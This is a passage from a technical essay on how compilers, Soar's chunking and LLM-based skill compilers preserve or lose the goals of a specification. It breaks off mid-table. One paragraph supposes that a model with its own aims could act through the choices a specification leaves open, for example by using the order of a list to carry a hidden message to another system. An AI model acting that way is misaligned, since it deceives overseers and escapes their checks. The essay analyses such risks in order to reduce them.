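A toy compiler shows why the first is weaker. Its target language lets any code read private variables. If a private variable holds the secret 7, a hostile library can read and print it. A source library that always prints 7 could have produced the same run, so the run breaks no trace property that held in the source. But if the program runs twice, with secrets 7 and 8, the hostile library prints the right number both times. No source library could do that, because it can't read the secret and so can't change its output to match.

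Preserving every hyperproperty is highly restrictive because the target must keep every behaviour of the source, as in bisimulation. CompCert could then no longer choose one evaluation order for `f() + g()`, and no compiler could replace a scheduler that runs threads in any order with one that uses a fixed order. A compiler that preserves only the hyperproperties that still hold when runs are removed can make such choices, but it must still hide the program's data. Abate and colleagues conclude that richer goals generally make efficient protection harder, so each application needs its own compromise.

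They proved that even their strongest definition can be met, though only for a translation between two very simple languages. *SECOMP* (2024) deals with C programs divided into compartments and aims for a weaker variant that covers only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens.

Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* changes the specification instead. Its method, pop-refinement, defines a specification as a set of acceptable programs, and each development step narrows the set. The initial set excludes any program that always outputs the secret bit, so no later step can produce one. This rules out only the optimisations that violate a stated requirement. However, someone has to state the secrecy requirement at the start, whereas Leroy's kind of theorem also covers trace properties that nobody has thought of yet.

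### A proof that compilation keeps constant time

Barthe and colleagues proved in Rocq that a slightly modified CompCert preserves constant time. They changed the passes that could introduce leaks. They also made the compiler use conditional moves, processor instructions that select one of two values without a branch.

CompCert's existing simulations follow a single run, but constant time is defined by comparing two. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2025) describes a condition that avoids this comparison by requiring that some function compute the target's log from the source's log alone. Two source runs with equal logs then lead to equal target logs. Translating `s * a + (1 - s) * b` into a branch violates this condition because the source's log for that line is the same for both values of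 s, so no function could use it to compute a log that contains s.

The compiler therefore cannot use optimisations that turn calculations on secrets into branches or memory lookups. Many other optimisations are unaffected, so Barthe and colleagues needed only mild changes.

The guarantee also depends on what the log records. Modern processors guess which way a branch will go and start executing instructions before the outcome is known. These instructions can leave traces of secrets that the ordinary log doesn't contain. This case needed a separate proof, which *Preservation of Speculative Constant-Time by Compilation* (Arranz Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, 2025) gives for a small compiler with some of the critical passes of Jasmin, a compiler for cryptographic code.

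### Choosing once from a menu

The proof for CompCert assumes deterministic languages, so it leaves open what constant time means when the source gives the compiler a choice. Conoly and colleagues met this problem in Bedrock2, a language similar to C whose semantics doesn't fix the addresses of a program's temporary arrays. When a program uses an array, the log reveals the array's address. If the compiler could choose addresses freely, it could leak a secret bit by putting the array at address 1000 when the bit is 0 and at address 2000 when it is 1.

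Banning all choice would make optimisation impossible. Their solution is to limit what a choice may depend on:

```
address = A(everything in the log so far)
```

A is a fixed function that the semantics doesn't specify. The programmer has to prove the program secure for every possible A, and the compiler's proof shows that the compiler's choices follow some such function. Since A's only input is what the program has already revealed, the address can't reveal anything new.

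The same idea repairs the mail server. Compare two specifications:

```
Free choice: in every state of the server, the list has some order.
Menu:        there is one rule A such that, in every state,
             order = A(the employee's own messages).
```

Under the first, the order can change whenever the boss's inbox changes. Under the second, the developer can still pick any rule, such as newest first or alphabetical by sender, but once the rule is in place, two states that differ only in the boss's inbox produce the same list.

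Getting such a definition right takes care. In their first attempt, Conoly and colleagues forgot to record the chosen addresses in the log. If a program allocated two arrays in a row, A received the same input both times, so the semantics guaranteed that both arrays had the same address.

The method also forbids some reorderings. Suppose the source picks an arbitrary number x, then reads from an address w, then prints x. A compiler might move the read first, but then x would be chosen after w had entered the log and could depend on it, which the source ruled out. A second version of the compiler's specification allows such reorderings, but it protects only the log, not the printed values. The existing Bedrock2 compiler met both versions without changes. The proofs cover only programs that end, and they extend down to machine code but not to the processor.

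In 2026 Chlipala proposed the same design for AI systems more generally. People would list deterministic behaviours they know are acceptable, and the system would choose one. Its choice could surprise them, but only once and only within limits they had already approved.

The loss from this depends on what the rules may take into account. If other users' mail affects the order on the disk, the mail server could no longer use that order. The system must also choose its rule before it has access to any secrets, because the choice could otherwise reveal them. A menu of rules guarantees only the result of its worst rule. For example, "Always offer the appointment worth 0" is deterministic and leaks nothing, so it stays on the menu unless someone removes it.

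### When the translator has preferences

The translator decides whatever a specification leaves open. An ordinary compiler decides by fixed rules, mostly for speed, and harms secrecy as a side effect. A language model that writes the clinic's program from the instruction "offer the patient a free appointment" makes the choices its training made likely. It might write a program that always takes the first entry in the list, or one that treats some names differently from others. A validator that checks refinement would accept both programs, because the source permits every offer they make.

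A bias of this kind could also spread further than one programmer's habits. The arbitrary choices of a thousand programmers working for a thousand clinics will partly cancel out, but if the clinics all use the same model, the same choice may turn up everywhere. And if a model had aims of its own, it could pursue them most easily through the choices a specification leaves open, since no single run would violate the specification. The order of a list could carry a message to another system just as it carried the number 37.

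Whoever writes a goal can reduce this freedom by stating what each open choice may depend on. In Bedrock2, every such choice could depend on either anything or very little. The clinic might allow an offer to depend on the calendar and the patient's stated wishes, but not on the patient's name or postcode. A goal about averages needs a rule that applies to each run, such as "offer the earliest free appointment that the patient can attend". This rule is a trace property, so a correct compiler will preserve it.

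## How the Soar architecture turns its reasoning into rules

Soar is an architecture from the 1980s that compiles its own reasoning into rules. Programmers supply the knowledge for a task, and Soar supplies the memories, the decision-making and the learning. People have used it for robots, computer games and large simulations.

Soar calls this kind of compiling "chunking". Chunking follows a fixed procedure and has a record of every step, so it shows how much of a goal survives when an agent compiles its own knowledge under favourable conditions.

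### Operators and impasses

A Soar agent stores facts about the current situation, such as "request 12 names Northlab", in working memory. Its know-how consists of rules of the form "if these facts are present, add those". As Laird (2022) explains in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, every rule whose conditions match fires, so the rules don't compete with one another and many can fire at once.

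The agent chooses between operators, which are possible actions such as looking up a firm or sending a file. Some rules propose operators and others create preferences, for example that A is better than B or that C is a last resort. A fixed procedure then picks one operator, and further rules carry it out.

Soar reaches an impasse when no rule proposes an operator, when the preferences leave several operators tied, or when no rule specifies how to carry out the chosen one. It then opens a substate (called a subgoal in older papers), a separate workspace in which the agent can plan, simulate the effects of actions or search its long-term memories. Reasoning in the substate also uses operators, so it can reach an impasse of its own and open another substate below it. Anything this reasoning adds to the state above is called a result. Once the agent can decide again, Soar deletes the rest of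 the substate.

### From a substate to a rule

Without learning, the agent would repeat the same reasoning at the next similar request. Suppose the clinic's agent must decide on a request, reaches an impasse, and fires two rules in the substate:

```
A: if request r names firm f
   and the registry lists agreement a for f
   then note in the substate that a covers r

B: if the substate notes that a covers r
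   and a has the status "valid"
   then mark r "may send"
```

In this case r is request 12, f is Northlab and a is agreement 7. The request belongs to the state above, so the mark on it is a result, and chunking begins. Soar's *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a chapter of the manual, describes nine components, which come down to four steps:

1. While the rules fire, Soar records which facts each one matched, and which variables and tests the rule contains.
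2. Soar traces back from the result. Rule B produced it from two facts. The valid status was already in the state above, so it becomes a condition of the new rule. The note came from the substate, so Soar goes back to rule A, which made it. Both of A's facts were in the state above, and they become conditions too.
3. Soar replaces 12, Northlab and 7 with variables, because A and B would have treated any other request, firm or agreement in the same way. It keeps "valid" because B tests for that word.
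4. Soar adds the new rule to the agent's memory:

```
if request r names firm f
and the registry lists agreement a for f
and a has the status "valid"
then mark r "may send"
```

The next time a firm with a valid agreement makes a request, this rule fires immediately and no impasse occurs. In some agents, one learned rule replaces hundreds of rule firings.

Earlier versions of Soar recorded the matched facts but not the variables behind them, so they learned much narrower rules. In the manual's comparison of the two methods on an arithmetic agent, version 9.4 learned 1,263 rules and version 9.6 learned 8. One of the old rules, which covers subtractions such as 500 − 7, gives 3 as the answer for the first column when that column has 0 above 7 and the next two have 0 and 5 on top. The corresponding new rule applies whenever the upper digit is smaller than the lower one, the next column has 0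 on top and the one after that has at least 1. It covers 45 × 9 = 405 combinations of digits, each of which would have needed its own rule before.

ACT-R, another long-established architecture, compiles in smaller pieces. According to Laird's *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), it merges two rules that fire in succession and must learn the merged rule several times before using it in their place. Soar compiles everything in the substate that led to the result into a rule, which it uses immediately, so a faulty rule can do harm the first time it matches.

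### What counts as a correct rule

Soar's manual calls a learned rule correct if it produces exactly the results the original reasoning would have produced. If someone blocked the rule, the agent should reach an impasse, reason as before and arrive at the same result.

This resembles semantic preservation, with the agent's own reasoning as the source and the new rule as the target. But a compiler reads the whole source program, including branches that no run has taken, while chunking works only from the record of a single episode. However, the new rule doesn't have to cover every situation, because where it fails to match, the agent reaches an impasse and reasons as before. A rule that is too narrow therefore only slows the agent down. The manual calls a rule over-general if it can apply where the original reasoning would never have occurred, and every over-general rule is incorrect.

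For rules like A and B, one episode is enough to justify the new rule. Suppose the new rule's three conditions hold in some other situation. Then A's conditions hold, so A would fire in a substate and write its note. B's conditions would then hold too, so B would mark the request. No other fact could prevent this, because A and B fire whenever their conditions match and test only for things that are present. By induction, the same argument works for a chain of any length.

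This induction fails when the reasoning involves a choice between operators, chance, or the absence of a fact. Laird writes that the current design ensures rules that are correct relative to the reasoning in the substate, but the manual lists known exceptions, most of them in cases where the induction fails. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* proves a guarantee for a modified version of chunking, but it concerns speed. It shows that the computation needed to use a learned rule is bounded by the computation needed for the problem solving it replaces.

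### How "use last" becomes "do first"

Suppose the clinic wants its own radiologist to read scans whenever possible, and an outside firm to read them only as a last resort. A programmer writes:

```
propose "read in-house" if r is a scan
                        and the radiologist is in
propose "send out"      if r is a scan
                        and firm f has a valid agreement
"send out" is worst
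```

In Soar, "worst" means that the agent should use an operator only when no other remains. On Monday the radiologist is away. A scan arrives, and the agent reaches an impasse. Only "send out" is available in the substate, so the agent selects it, and the result is an order to send the scan to Northlab.

Soar now traces back from the order. The order came from the rule that carries out "send out", and that operator came from the second proposal, which tested for a scan and a valid agreement. The new rule is therefore:

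```
if r is a scan
and firm f has a valid agreement
then order r sent to f
```

On Tuesday the radiologist is back. When a scan arrives, the new rule matches at once and triggers the command to send it to Northlab. No impasse occurs, so the agent never considers reading the scan in-house. The original reasoning was sound, and the new rule satisfies `!send W valid` if the agent checks agreements first. But the new rule omits the clinic's wish to keep scans in-house, because the program expressed that wish through the order in which the agent tries its options and not as a condition for sending.

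Soar deliberately leaves most preferences out of learned rules because its designers expected preferences to speed up the search for a result without affecting whether the result was correct. The conditions for proposing an operator and the test for success were supposed to contain everything that determined correctness. If so, tracing the preferences would only make the rules narrower. The manual now acknowledges that programmers can have good reasons to design agents differently.

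A setting called `add-osk` makes Soar trace the preferences that decided a choice. Going by the manual's account of which preferences it traces, its effect here depends on how the programmer wrote the proposal:

| The program | Does the learned rule require the radiologist to be away? |
|---|---|
| Proposes "read in-house" only if the radiologist is in | No, even with `add-osk`, because "send out" had no rival on Monday and no preference decided anything |
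| Always proposes "read in-house" and rejects it if the radiologist is away | Only with `add-osk` |
| Always proposes "read in-house" and prohibits it if the radiologist is away | Yes |

All three programs behave the same way until the agent starts to learn. "Reject" and "prohibit" both rule out an operator, but Soar treats a prohibition as part of what makes a result correct and always traces it.

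Soar's *chunk*, the reference page for the command that controls learning, describes `add-osk` as an experimental setting that is off by default because it slows the agent down. But the page's list of settings shows it as on, so anyone who relies on it should check whether it is on.

### Other conditions that go missing

A learned rule can also lose a condition that requires a fact to be absent. Suppose a third rule in the substate notes any complaint about a firm, and rule B also requires that there be no such note. Northlab has no complaints, so B fires. Soar can trace a fact to the rule that created it, but it has no record of why a fact is absent. It therefore drops the requirement, and the learned rule will also approve firms with complaints. If the complaints were in the state above and B tested for their absence there, the learned rule would keep the test.

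Some agents use an impasse as a signal. An agent might run every check it has, get stuck because none is left, and then mark the request "cleared". The mark depends only on the fact that a further substate opened, so Soar finds no conditions for a new rule and discards that rule. But the mark still appears, and any rule that Soar later builds on it will lack whatever the checks established. To prevent this, a programmer can use what the manual calls "a bit of a hack" and make the rule that adds the mark test a special fact called `quiescence`. Soar then learns nothing from that reasoning or from anything based on it.

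Soar can also learn an incorrect rule from a random choice. If the agent picks at random between a morning and an afternoon appointment, a rule learned from one pick might offer the morning every time. By Soar's definition this rule is incorrect, because the original reasoning might have offered the afternoon. Soar's standard is stricter here than CompCert's, since refinement lets an ordinary compiler narrow the choices in the source program.

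A learned rule can also apply in the right situations and still do the wrong thing. Suppose a patient has three allergies, and a rule in the substate adds the fact "has an allergy" for each. Soar merges identical facts, so a second rule that matches this fact produces only one warning. The learned rule tests for the allergies directly, so it matches three times and produces three warnings.

The remaining cause involves Soar's two long-term memories, which store general facts and past events. Suppose the agent recalls that Northlab's agreement is valid instead of reading the registry. Soar treats a fact recalled into the substate as part of the substate, so the fact does not become a condition of the learned rule. The rule then approves requests without testing the agreement and, like the earlier program with a copied registry, continues to do so after the agreement ends. Even a rule that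 kept the recalled fact could go wrong, because a memory search may return whichever item is most active at the time, and that item could be different next time.

Some designers use this gap to teach agents by instruction. A rule that had the instruction among its conditions would be useless, since someone would have to repeat the instruction each time. The agent therefore stores the instruction in long-term memory, recalls it in a substate and acts on it there. The reasoning must also test the facts in the state above that the instruction is about, so that the learned rule is not over-general. Because the learned rule works without the instruction, changing the stored instruction later does not change the rule.

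### Filters, narrower rules and repairs

Soar's developers planned a filter for most of these causes, which would stop Soar from learning a rule when the cause was present. The agent would then reach the same impasse next time and reason it through again. This costs the same as a validator's rejection: time, but not correctness. In version 9.6, however, most of the protection is missing:

| Cause | What Soar does |
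|---|---|
| Preferences between operators | Traces "require" and "prohibit", and others only with `add-osk` |
| Absence of a fact in the substate | Has a working filter, but lets the rule form by default |
| Random choice | Learns no rule, according to the manual; the command page lists the filter as not yet enabled |
| Running out of options | Learns no rule if the programmer tests `quiescence` |
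| Merged facts | Filter not yet enabled |
| Recalled memories | Filter not yet enabled |

The one working filter lets rules through by default because many agents test for absence harmlessly. In some agents, these tests are so common that the filter would prevent all learning. The documentation's disagreement about random choice matters because the command page states that Soar "will currently allow" this case. Laird supports the manual, at least for choices based on numeric preferences, which Soar uses to learn from rewards. He also describes plans to accept such rules once enough experience shows that they are very probably correct, which would be a weaker standard than the manual's definition.

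Chunking as a whole is off unless a programmer turns it on, and the programmer can limit it to chosen substates.

Soar does protect correctness automatically in one situation, by learning a narrower rule. Suppose one rule in the substate adds two numbers and another accepts the total if it is below 5. A Soar rule cannot have "x + y is less than 5" as a condition, so if the numbers were 1 and 2, Soar keeps them as constants and the learned rule applies only to that pair. The rule misses other valid pairs, such as 1 and 3, but it never wrongly accepts a pair such as 4 and 3.

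Soar can also show a developer which rule firings contributed to a learned rule, and count the learned rules that relied on something being absent or on recalled memories. The Soar command page describes another tool that the developers have not yet built. When a learned rule matched, Soar would hold it back, let the impasse happen and check whether the reasoning produced the same rule again. The tool is meant to measure how much time the rule saves, but it would also flag cases where the reasoning did not produce a duplicate. It would work much like translation validation, applied to one situation at a time, and on Tuesday it could have caught the rule about scans.

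### Facts that the reasoning did not use

Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1985), in *Chunking in Soar*, explain an early version of the mechanism with the Eight Puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a frame of nine cells. In one episode, the agent needs to move the empty cell to the centre and finds that moving tile 8 left achieves this. The agent never examined the tile's number in its reasoning, so the rule it learns does not mention tile 8 and can apply to other tiles.

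Laird and colleagues call this omission of untested details the principal source of generality in chunking, but it also caused the error in the rule about scans. The number on the tile was absent from the reasoning because it was irrelevant. The radiologist's absence did matter, but no rule that led to the order tested for it, so it is missing from the record that Soar traces, just as the tile number is. Fixed rules and a complete record of the reasoning are therefore not enough to preserve a goal, because any part of the goal that the agent satisfied without testing a condition can be left out of the new rule.

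For speed, the early version also removed conditions that hardly narrowed down when a rule would match. In the Eight Puzzle, some of these conditions had together required the empty cell's destination to have four neighbours, which is true only of the centre. Laird and colleagues acknowledge that such removals slightly raise the chance of an over-general rule, but report that this had never caused a problem in practice. Their main example gives limited reassurance, because the puzzle has an explicit goal state against which the agent can check its progress, and a bad move is easier to undo than sending a patient's scan to an outside firm.

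In *Recovery from Incorrect Knowledge in Soar*, Laird (1988) proposes that the agent correct the decisions a faulty rule leads to and leave the stored rule alone, which requires no change to the architecture. But the agent needs some sign that a decision was wrong. At the clinic it would have none, because Northlab would read the scan and return a good report.

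## How language models turn skills and learned behaviour into programs

Soar can trace each condition of a new rule back to a fact that its reasoning used. A language model keeps no such record when it writes a program, so someone has to compare the program with its source afterwards. The source may be a skill, which is a written procedure that the model has to interpret, or a trained network, whose knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

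Voyager, a 2023 agent, was a forerunner of systems that compile skills. According to *Compile Away Uncertainty* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), it built a collection of programs from its successes in an environment and refined them with feedback from running them. A program that carries out a privacy rule must not only succeed but also take the steps the rule prescribes, even when the result would look the same without them.

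### From instructions to a program

SIGIL turns a skill into a program that controls the procedure and calls a model only where the instructions leave something to judgment. Dantanarayana and colleagues divide the translation into four stages:

1. A model reads the skill and lists its requirements. For each one it records the passage it comes from, whether the skill requires, permits or prohibits the behaviour, and when the requirement applies. A model acting as critic then compares the list with the skill and looks for omissions.
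2. The model arranges the requirements as a graph, using 13 kinds of instruction.
3. SIGIL checks the graph. It repairs simple faults itself and returns the others to the model. If faults remain after a fixed number of rounds, compilation fails.
4. Fixed rules turn the graph into code, without any model.

For the clinic, a simplified graph looks like this:

```
SELECT   patient data or not?   -> kind
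BRANCH   not patient data       -> ordinary handling
         patient data           -> next line
OBSERVE  look up the firm       -> status
BRANCH   "valid"                -> ACT: send the data
         anything else          -> RETURN: blocked
```

`SELECT` asks a model to choose between given answers, `OBSERVE` fetches a value from outside, and `ACT` changes something outside. If the model answers "patient data", the program can't reach `ACT` unless the registry returns "valid". If the model wrongly answers "not patient data", the program takes a path that doesn't require a registry lookup. The rule "never place patient data in logs" also depends on a model's answer, because SIGIL can exclude every path that passes identified patient data to a logging instruction but relies on a model to identify that data.

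The checks in the third stage are of two sorts:

| Question | Who answers it |
|---|---|
| Do all references lead to an existing passage, tool or instruction? | A program |
| Does each instruction receive values of the right type on every path? | A program |
| Are the branches and loops well formed? | A program |
| Does the cited passage support the requirement? | A model |
| Do the instructions carry out the requirement, with its conditions and order? | A model |
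| Is each piece of guidance attached to the step that needs it? | A model |

Suppose the model reads "agreement in force" as "agreement on file". The graph then tests whether the registry has an entry for the firm, and it passes all the mechanical checks. Only another model's reading of the same sentence could expose the mistake. Dantanarayana and colleagues state that a graph which passes every check may still rest on an incomplete or wrong interpretation. The fourth stage, by contrast, works like an ordinary compiler, so a proof like Leroy's could cover it if someone gave both of its languages a formal semantics.

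### What 100% adherence measures

Dantanarayana and colleagues tested SIGIL on 11 public skills in which following the procedure is part of doing the job correctly, such as privacy compliance, security audits and clinical reports. They wrote three tasks for each skill and ran each of the 33 tasks three times. Three models compiled every skill once, and four models, from Claude Opus 5 to the small Llama-3.1-8B, ran the compiled skills. For comparison, the same four models also worked directly from the original instructions.

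Adherence is the share of applicable requirements that a run satisfies, including their order. The four models averaged between 26.2% and 54.0% when they worked from the instructions. They all averaged 100% with programs compiled by Claude Opus 5, and between 96.4% and 100% with programs from the other two compilers. Revising the instructions helped much less. A method that revised them over 45 trials to improve adherence raised GPT-4o's average from 32.6% to 37.2%.

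The compilers differed in how much of each skill they built into the program:

| Compiler | Built into the structure | Left as instructions to a model | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.7% | 16.3% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 81.1% | 18.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72.3% | 25.2% | 2.5% |

A model performs some of the steps in the first column. The program ensures that the model is called, but not that its answer is right. SIGIL's checks did not catch the missing 2.5%, even though they included a critic designed to find omissions.

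GPT-5 drafted the reference list of requirements, which human experts then corrected, and judged which requirements the agent had met in each run. It could use the structure of the compiled program as evidence, which a direct run doesn't have, so it may have given the compiled program some credit for safeguards in its code.

Llama-3.1-8B's perfect score also needs explaining. The scoring rules count a wrong answer from a required model call as a failure, so 100% means that a model that scored 26.2% on its own made every relevant judgment correctly in 99 runs and followed every instruction the program did not enforce. Narrow questions may have made this possible, but a lenient judge would have produced the same score.

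A second test, which did not depend on GPT-5, used SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks with their own automatic checks. Compiled skills raised the average scores of all four models by 3.5 to 35.7 percentage points. This confirms that compilation helps agents finish tasks, but finishing a task is weaker evidence that the agent followed the procedure.

### Turning rules into questions about a graph

*HEXIS* (WorldBuilder013 and Li, September 2026) compiles a skill into a state machine, in which each state performs one operation and explicit conditions determine which state comes next. The model that extracts the rules must quote the skill for each one, and a program discards any rule whose quotation doesn't occur in the text. This keeps out rules based on invented passages, but the model can still miss a rule or misread one.

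HEXIS then checks three kinds of rule by asking which states the machine can reach:

| Rule | Check |
|---|---|
| The agent must do A | Delete all states that do A. No successful end may remain reachable. |
| A comes before B | Delete all states that do A. No state that does B may remain reachable. |
| The agent must never do A | The machine has no state that does A. |

Suppose the clinic's machine reads a request, looks up the firm and sends the data. Deleting the lookup step makes the sending step unreachable, so the machine passes. If the machine could also skip from reading to sending for urgent requests, the sending step would still be reachable and the machine would fail. The check covers every path, including those no test has taken.

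However, the check does not test the conditions on those paths. A machine that looks up the firm and then sends the data regardless of what the registry returns also passes, because a lookup still comes first. The check therefore establishes `!send W lookup`, which is weaker than `!send W valid`.

HEXIS also improves its machines with records of an agent's earlier runs. It makes each change on a copy, and adopts the copy only if it passes the checks and still reproduces every record accepted so far. WorldBuilder013 and Li prove a bound on how often the resulting machine will fail to reproduce a new record. After n accepted records, with probability at least 1 − δ:

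```
failure rate <= (2 * L * ln(2C) + ln(1/δ)) / n
```

L is the length of the machine's description, and C is the number of different symbols it can use. The bound shrinks as records accumulate, but it is too loose to be useful at the scale of the experiments. The largest development set had 487 tasks. With one record for each, 100 different characters and δ = 0.05, the bound drops below 1 only if the machine's description fits into 45 characters. The bound also concerns agreement with past runs, some of which had failed, and a run can differ from the skill's instructions.

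In experiments on four benchmarks with four models, the machines did better than an agent reading the skill in 15 of 16 settings and tied in the other, with an average gain of 16.2 percentage points. When WorldBuilder013 and Li gave the models the same machines as text to follow, success fell by 16.8 points on average, and compliance with the requested format, files and tools, which a program measured, fell by 28.0 points. The benefit therefore came from letting a program control the steps rather than from stating the procedure more clearly.

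### Compiling only what a test can check

SkillCompiler, which Yang and colleagues presented in October 2026, is more selective. It splits a skill into operations and gives each one a contract that specifies its inputs and outputs, what must be true before it runs, what should be true afterwards and how to check that. It compiles an operation only if the procedure is clear and a program can verify the effect. At the clinic, it would compile "look up the firm's status" but leave "decide whether this file contains patient data" to the model.

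The system runs each new program in an isolated environment and compares its effect with the contract. If the program fails, the system repairs it or leaves the operation to the model. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, agents with SkillCompiler succeeded in 98.26% of cases, against 79.60% for agents with no skills. When Yang and colleagues switched off the part that writes programs, success dropped to 53.48%, lower than with no skills. The share of tasks that succeeded in only some of three runs rose from 3% to 19%.

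A test run shows only that a program works for the inputs and conditions tested, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. On ALFWorld, about one in nine calls to the validated programs failed. The clinic's program with the copied registry could also pass this kind of validation.

### What repeated rewriting does to knowledge

Agents also revise what they have learned, often by editing the previous version. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied agents that write lessons and keep updating them. In one test, GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 puzzles without any lessons. The researchers then had it write lessons from the correct solutions to those puzzles, updating them after each one. After ten rounds, its accuracy with the lessons fell to 52.6%. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, its accuracy stayed at 100%.

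A larger repeat, with ten runs on 33 puzzles, showed a smaller decline, from 58.5% without lessons to 38.5% after ten rounds. Stronger models also declined. GPT-5.5's score, with full control over its own memory, rose from 78% to 80% and then fell to 68%.

Zhang and colleagues identify three causes. The models combined experiences that did not belong together, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, and fitted lessons too closely to a narrow run of examples. Lessons without their conditions resemble Soar's over-general rules. In the simulated household, for example, lessons about moving an object interfered with tasks that differed only in requiring the agent to clean the object first.

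They also varied what an update was allowed to do:

| How the memory changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model rewrites existing lessons | 43.2% |
| It only adds lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| It adds and deletes lessons but never edits them | 64.0% |
| It only adds lessons, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| It keeps the full records and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

Compiler passes that have been proved correct preserve a program's behaviour, however many are applied. When a model rewrites the program, the risk of losing a condition grows with each rewrite. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of losing a particular condition, that condition has about a 60% chance of surviving 50 rewrites.

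The study concerns written lessons, but a compiled skill that an agent keeps editing runs the same risk. The agent can avoid it as programmers ordinarily do, by changing the source and compiling it again instead of patching the compiled code. To do this, it must keep the original instructions or records. SIGIL links each requirement to a passage in the skill, which would help the agent find what to change.

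### From a network to a decision tree

A network that has learned by trial and error to balance a pole on a moving cart stores that skill only in its weights, and its behaviour is hard to verify. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate the network. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as "is the pole leaning more than three degrees to the right?", that ends in an action. Engineers can then verify the tree and run it in place of the network.

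*MAVIPER* (2022) sets out the method, which repeats four steps:

1. The current tree controls the system, and VIPER records the situations it meets.
2. The network supplies the action it would have taken in each situation.
3. VIPER draws training examples from all the situations so far, favouring those in which a mistake costs most.
4. It trains a new tree on these examples.

At the end, VIPER keeps the best tree from all the rounds. The tree has to control the actions in the first step because its small errors lead to situations the network never reaches, and the tree must learn to recover from them.

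In the third step, VIPER weights each situation by how much the worst possible action would lower the score the network predicts. With the pole upright, the score might drop from 100 to 99, which gives a weight of 1. With the pole about to fall, the score might drop from 80 to 0, so VIPER picks that situation 80 times as often.

The trees achieved perfect reward in the experiments but may not have behaved like the networks, because the weighting lets a tree differ from its network where this barely lowers the reward. In compiler-proof terms, VIPER is designed to preserve a specification, in this case a high score, and uses imitation to do so.

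### From a network to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, went a step further and extracted ordinary Python programs. Their method, MIPS, works on small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a hidden state, a set of numbers, from each item to the next. The addition of two binary numbers shows how it works:

1. **Training.** MIPS searches for the smallest network that gets every answer in a test batch right.
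2. **Simplification.** Many different sets of weights compute the same function, so MIPS converts the weights to a standard form. It also rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. **Finding the states.** The hidden states of the addition network fall into four tight clusters. MIPS reads them as the four combinations of two bits, which turn out to be the output digit and the carry.
4. **Finding formulas.** MIPS tabulates how each state and input lead to the next state, and looks for the shortest formulas that fit the table.

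The core of the resulting program is two lines, in which c and d are the next digits of the two numbers, a is the output digit and b is the carry:

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b + c + d > 1
```

The first line gives 1 if an odd number of the three bits are 1, and the second carries a 1 if at least two of them are. This is the column addition that children learn, and nobody had given the network the method.

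For tasks with whole numbers, the hidden states form a regular grid instead. If they lie at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so MIPS reads them as 1, 2, 4 and 5.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, wrote correct programs from examples for 30, but failed on 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. These results are now mainly of historical interest because language models have become far better at programming, but they also show how hard extraction was under favourable conditions. Michaud and colleagues had discarded every task their networks could not learn perfectly, and MIPS still failed on 30 of the remaining 62. In some cases, noise put a few wrong entries into the table, so no simple formula fitted. In others, such as finding the most frequent number in a list, the network used continuous quantities that do not fall into separate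 states.

The team proved one program correct, the binary addition program. They translated it into Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, added the necessary annotations, and showed that it agrees with Dafny's own addition for all ten-bit numbers. The proof does not cover the network. There are 1,048,576 pairs of ten-bit numbers, and a test batch of 65,536 examples contains at most a sixteenth of them, so the network could still differ from the program and be wrong on some of the rest.

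### Running the code instead of the network

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose making this the normal way to use powerful AI. Networks would discover algorithms and knowledge, but society would run only ordinary code that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. They argue that networks are powerful because they learn well, and that once a network has found a good algorithm, conventional software should be able to execute it just as efficiently.

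AI would write the code and the proof. People would decide on the specification with help from AI and keep control of the proof checker, which can be as short as 300 lines of Python. Tegmark and Omohundro see two ways to get the code. A model could write down its own knowledge, as a physicist writes down the laws of motion, or a second AI could extract the code from the first model's weights, as MIPS does on a small scale. They worry that the first way may need a model so capable that the method arrives too late.

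They also argue that no other approach can guarantee safety. A computer has finitely many states, so a safety property without a proof must have some way of failing, which a hostile AI might find. This is correct in principle, but a proof can be far too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one does not show that the system is unsafe.

A more practical difficulty is that much of what networks do well has no specification. Proving that a program recognises patient data would require a formal definition of patient data, and if the clinic had one, it would hardly need a network for the task. Tegmark and Omohundro start with goals that are easier to state, such as preventing anyone from accessing a computer without valid credentials.

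In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) conjectured that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge it can put into code. He pointed out that cats can't write programs, while people can write down a modest part of what they know. This comparison gives the conjecture some support, but people are also very good at recognising faces and can't write down how they do it. A more intelligent system might acquire this kind of knowledge faster than it learns to express it.

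Tegmark also reported that AI's success rate in formal verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. This result comes from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which used DafnyBench, a set of 782 existing programs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that each program lacks some of the hints that Dafny's verifier needs, and the model has to restore them without changing the specification. A typical hint is an equation that holds in every round of a loop, like r = g × i + 3 in Necula's example. The success rate therefore measures how often models restore the missing hints, not how well they perform extraction.

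The 96% is also the share of programs that at least one of several models completed. The best single model completed 89%, which is the figure to compare with the earlier 68%, also from one model. Writing the program as well as the proof was harder, with success rates from 27% to 82% depending on the language. Models have improved since, but none of these tasks began with a network's weights, so the results support only the last steps of the proposal.

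### Faithful to the network or to the specification

Extracted code could match the network, the specification or both, and the evidence differs for each:

| Method | Evidence that the code matches the network | Evidence that it meets the specification |
|---|---|---|
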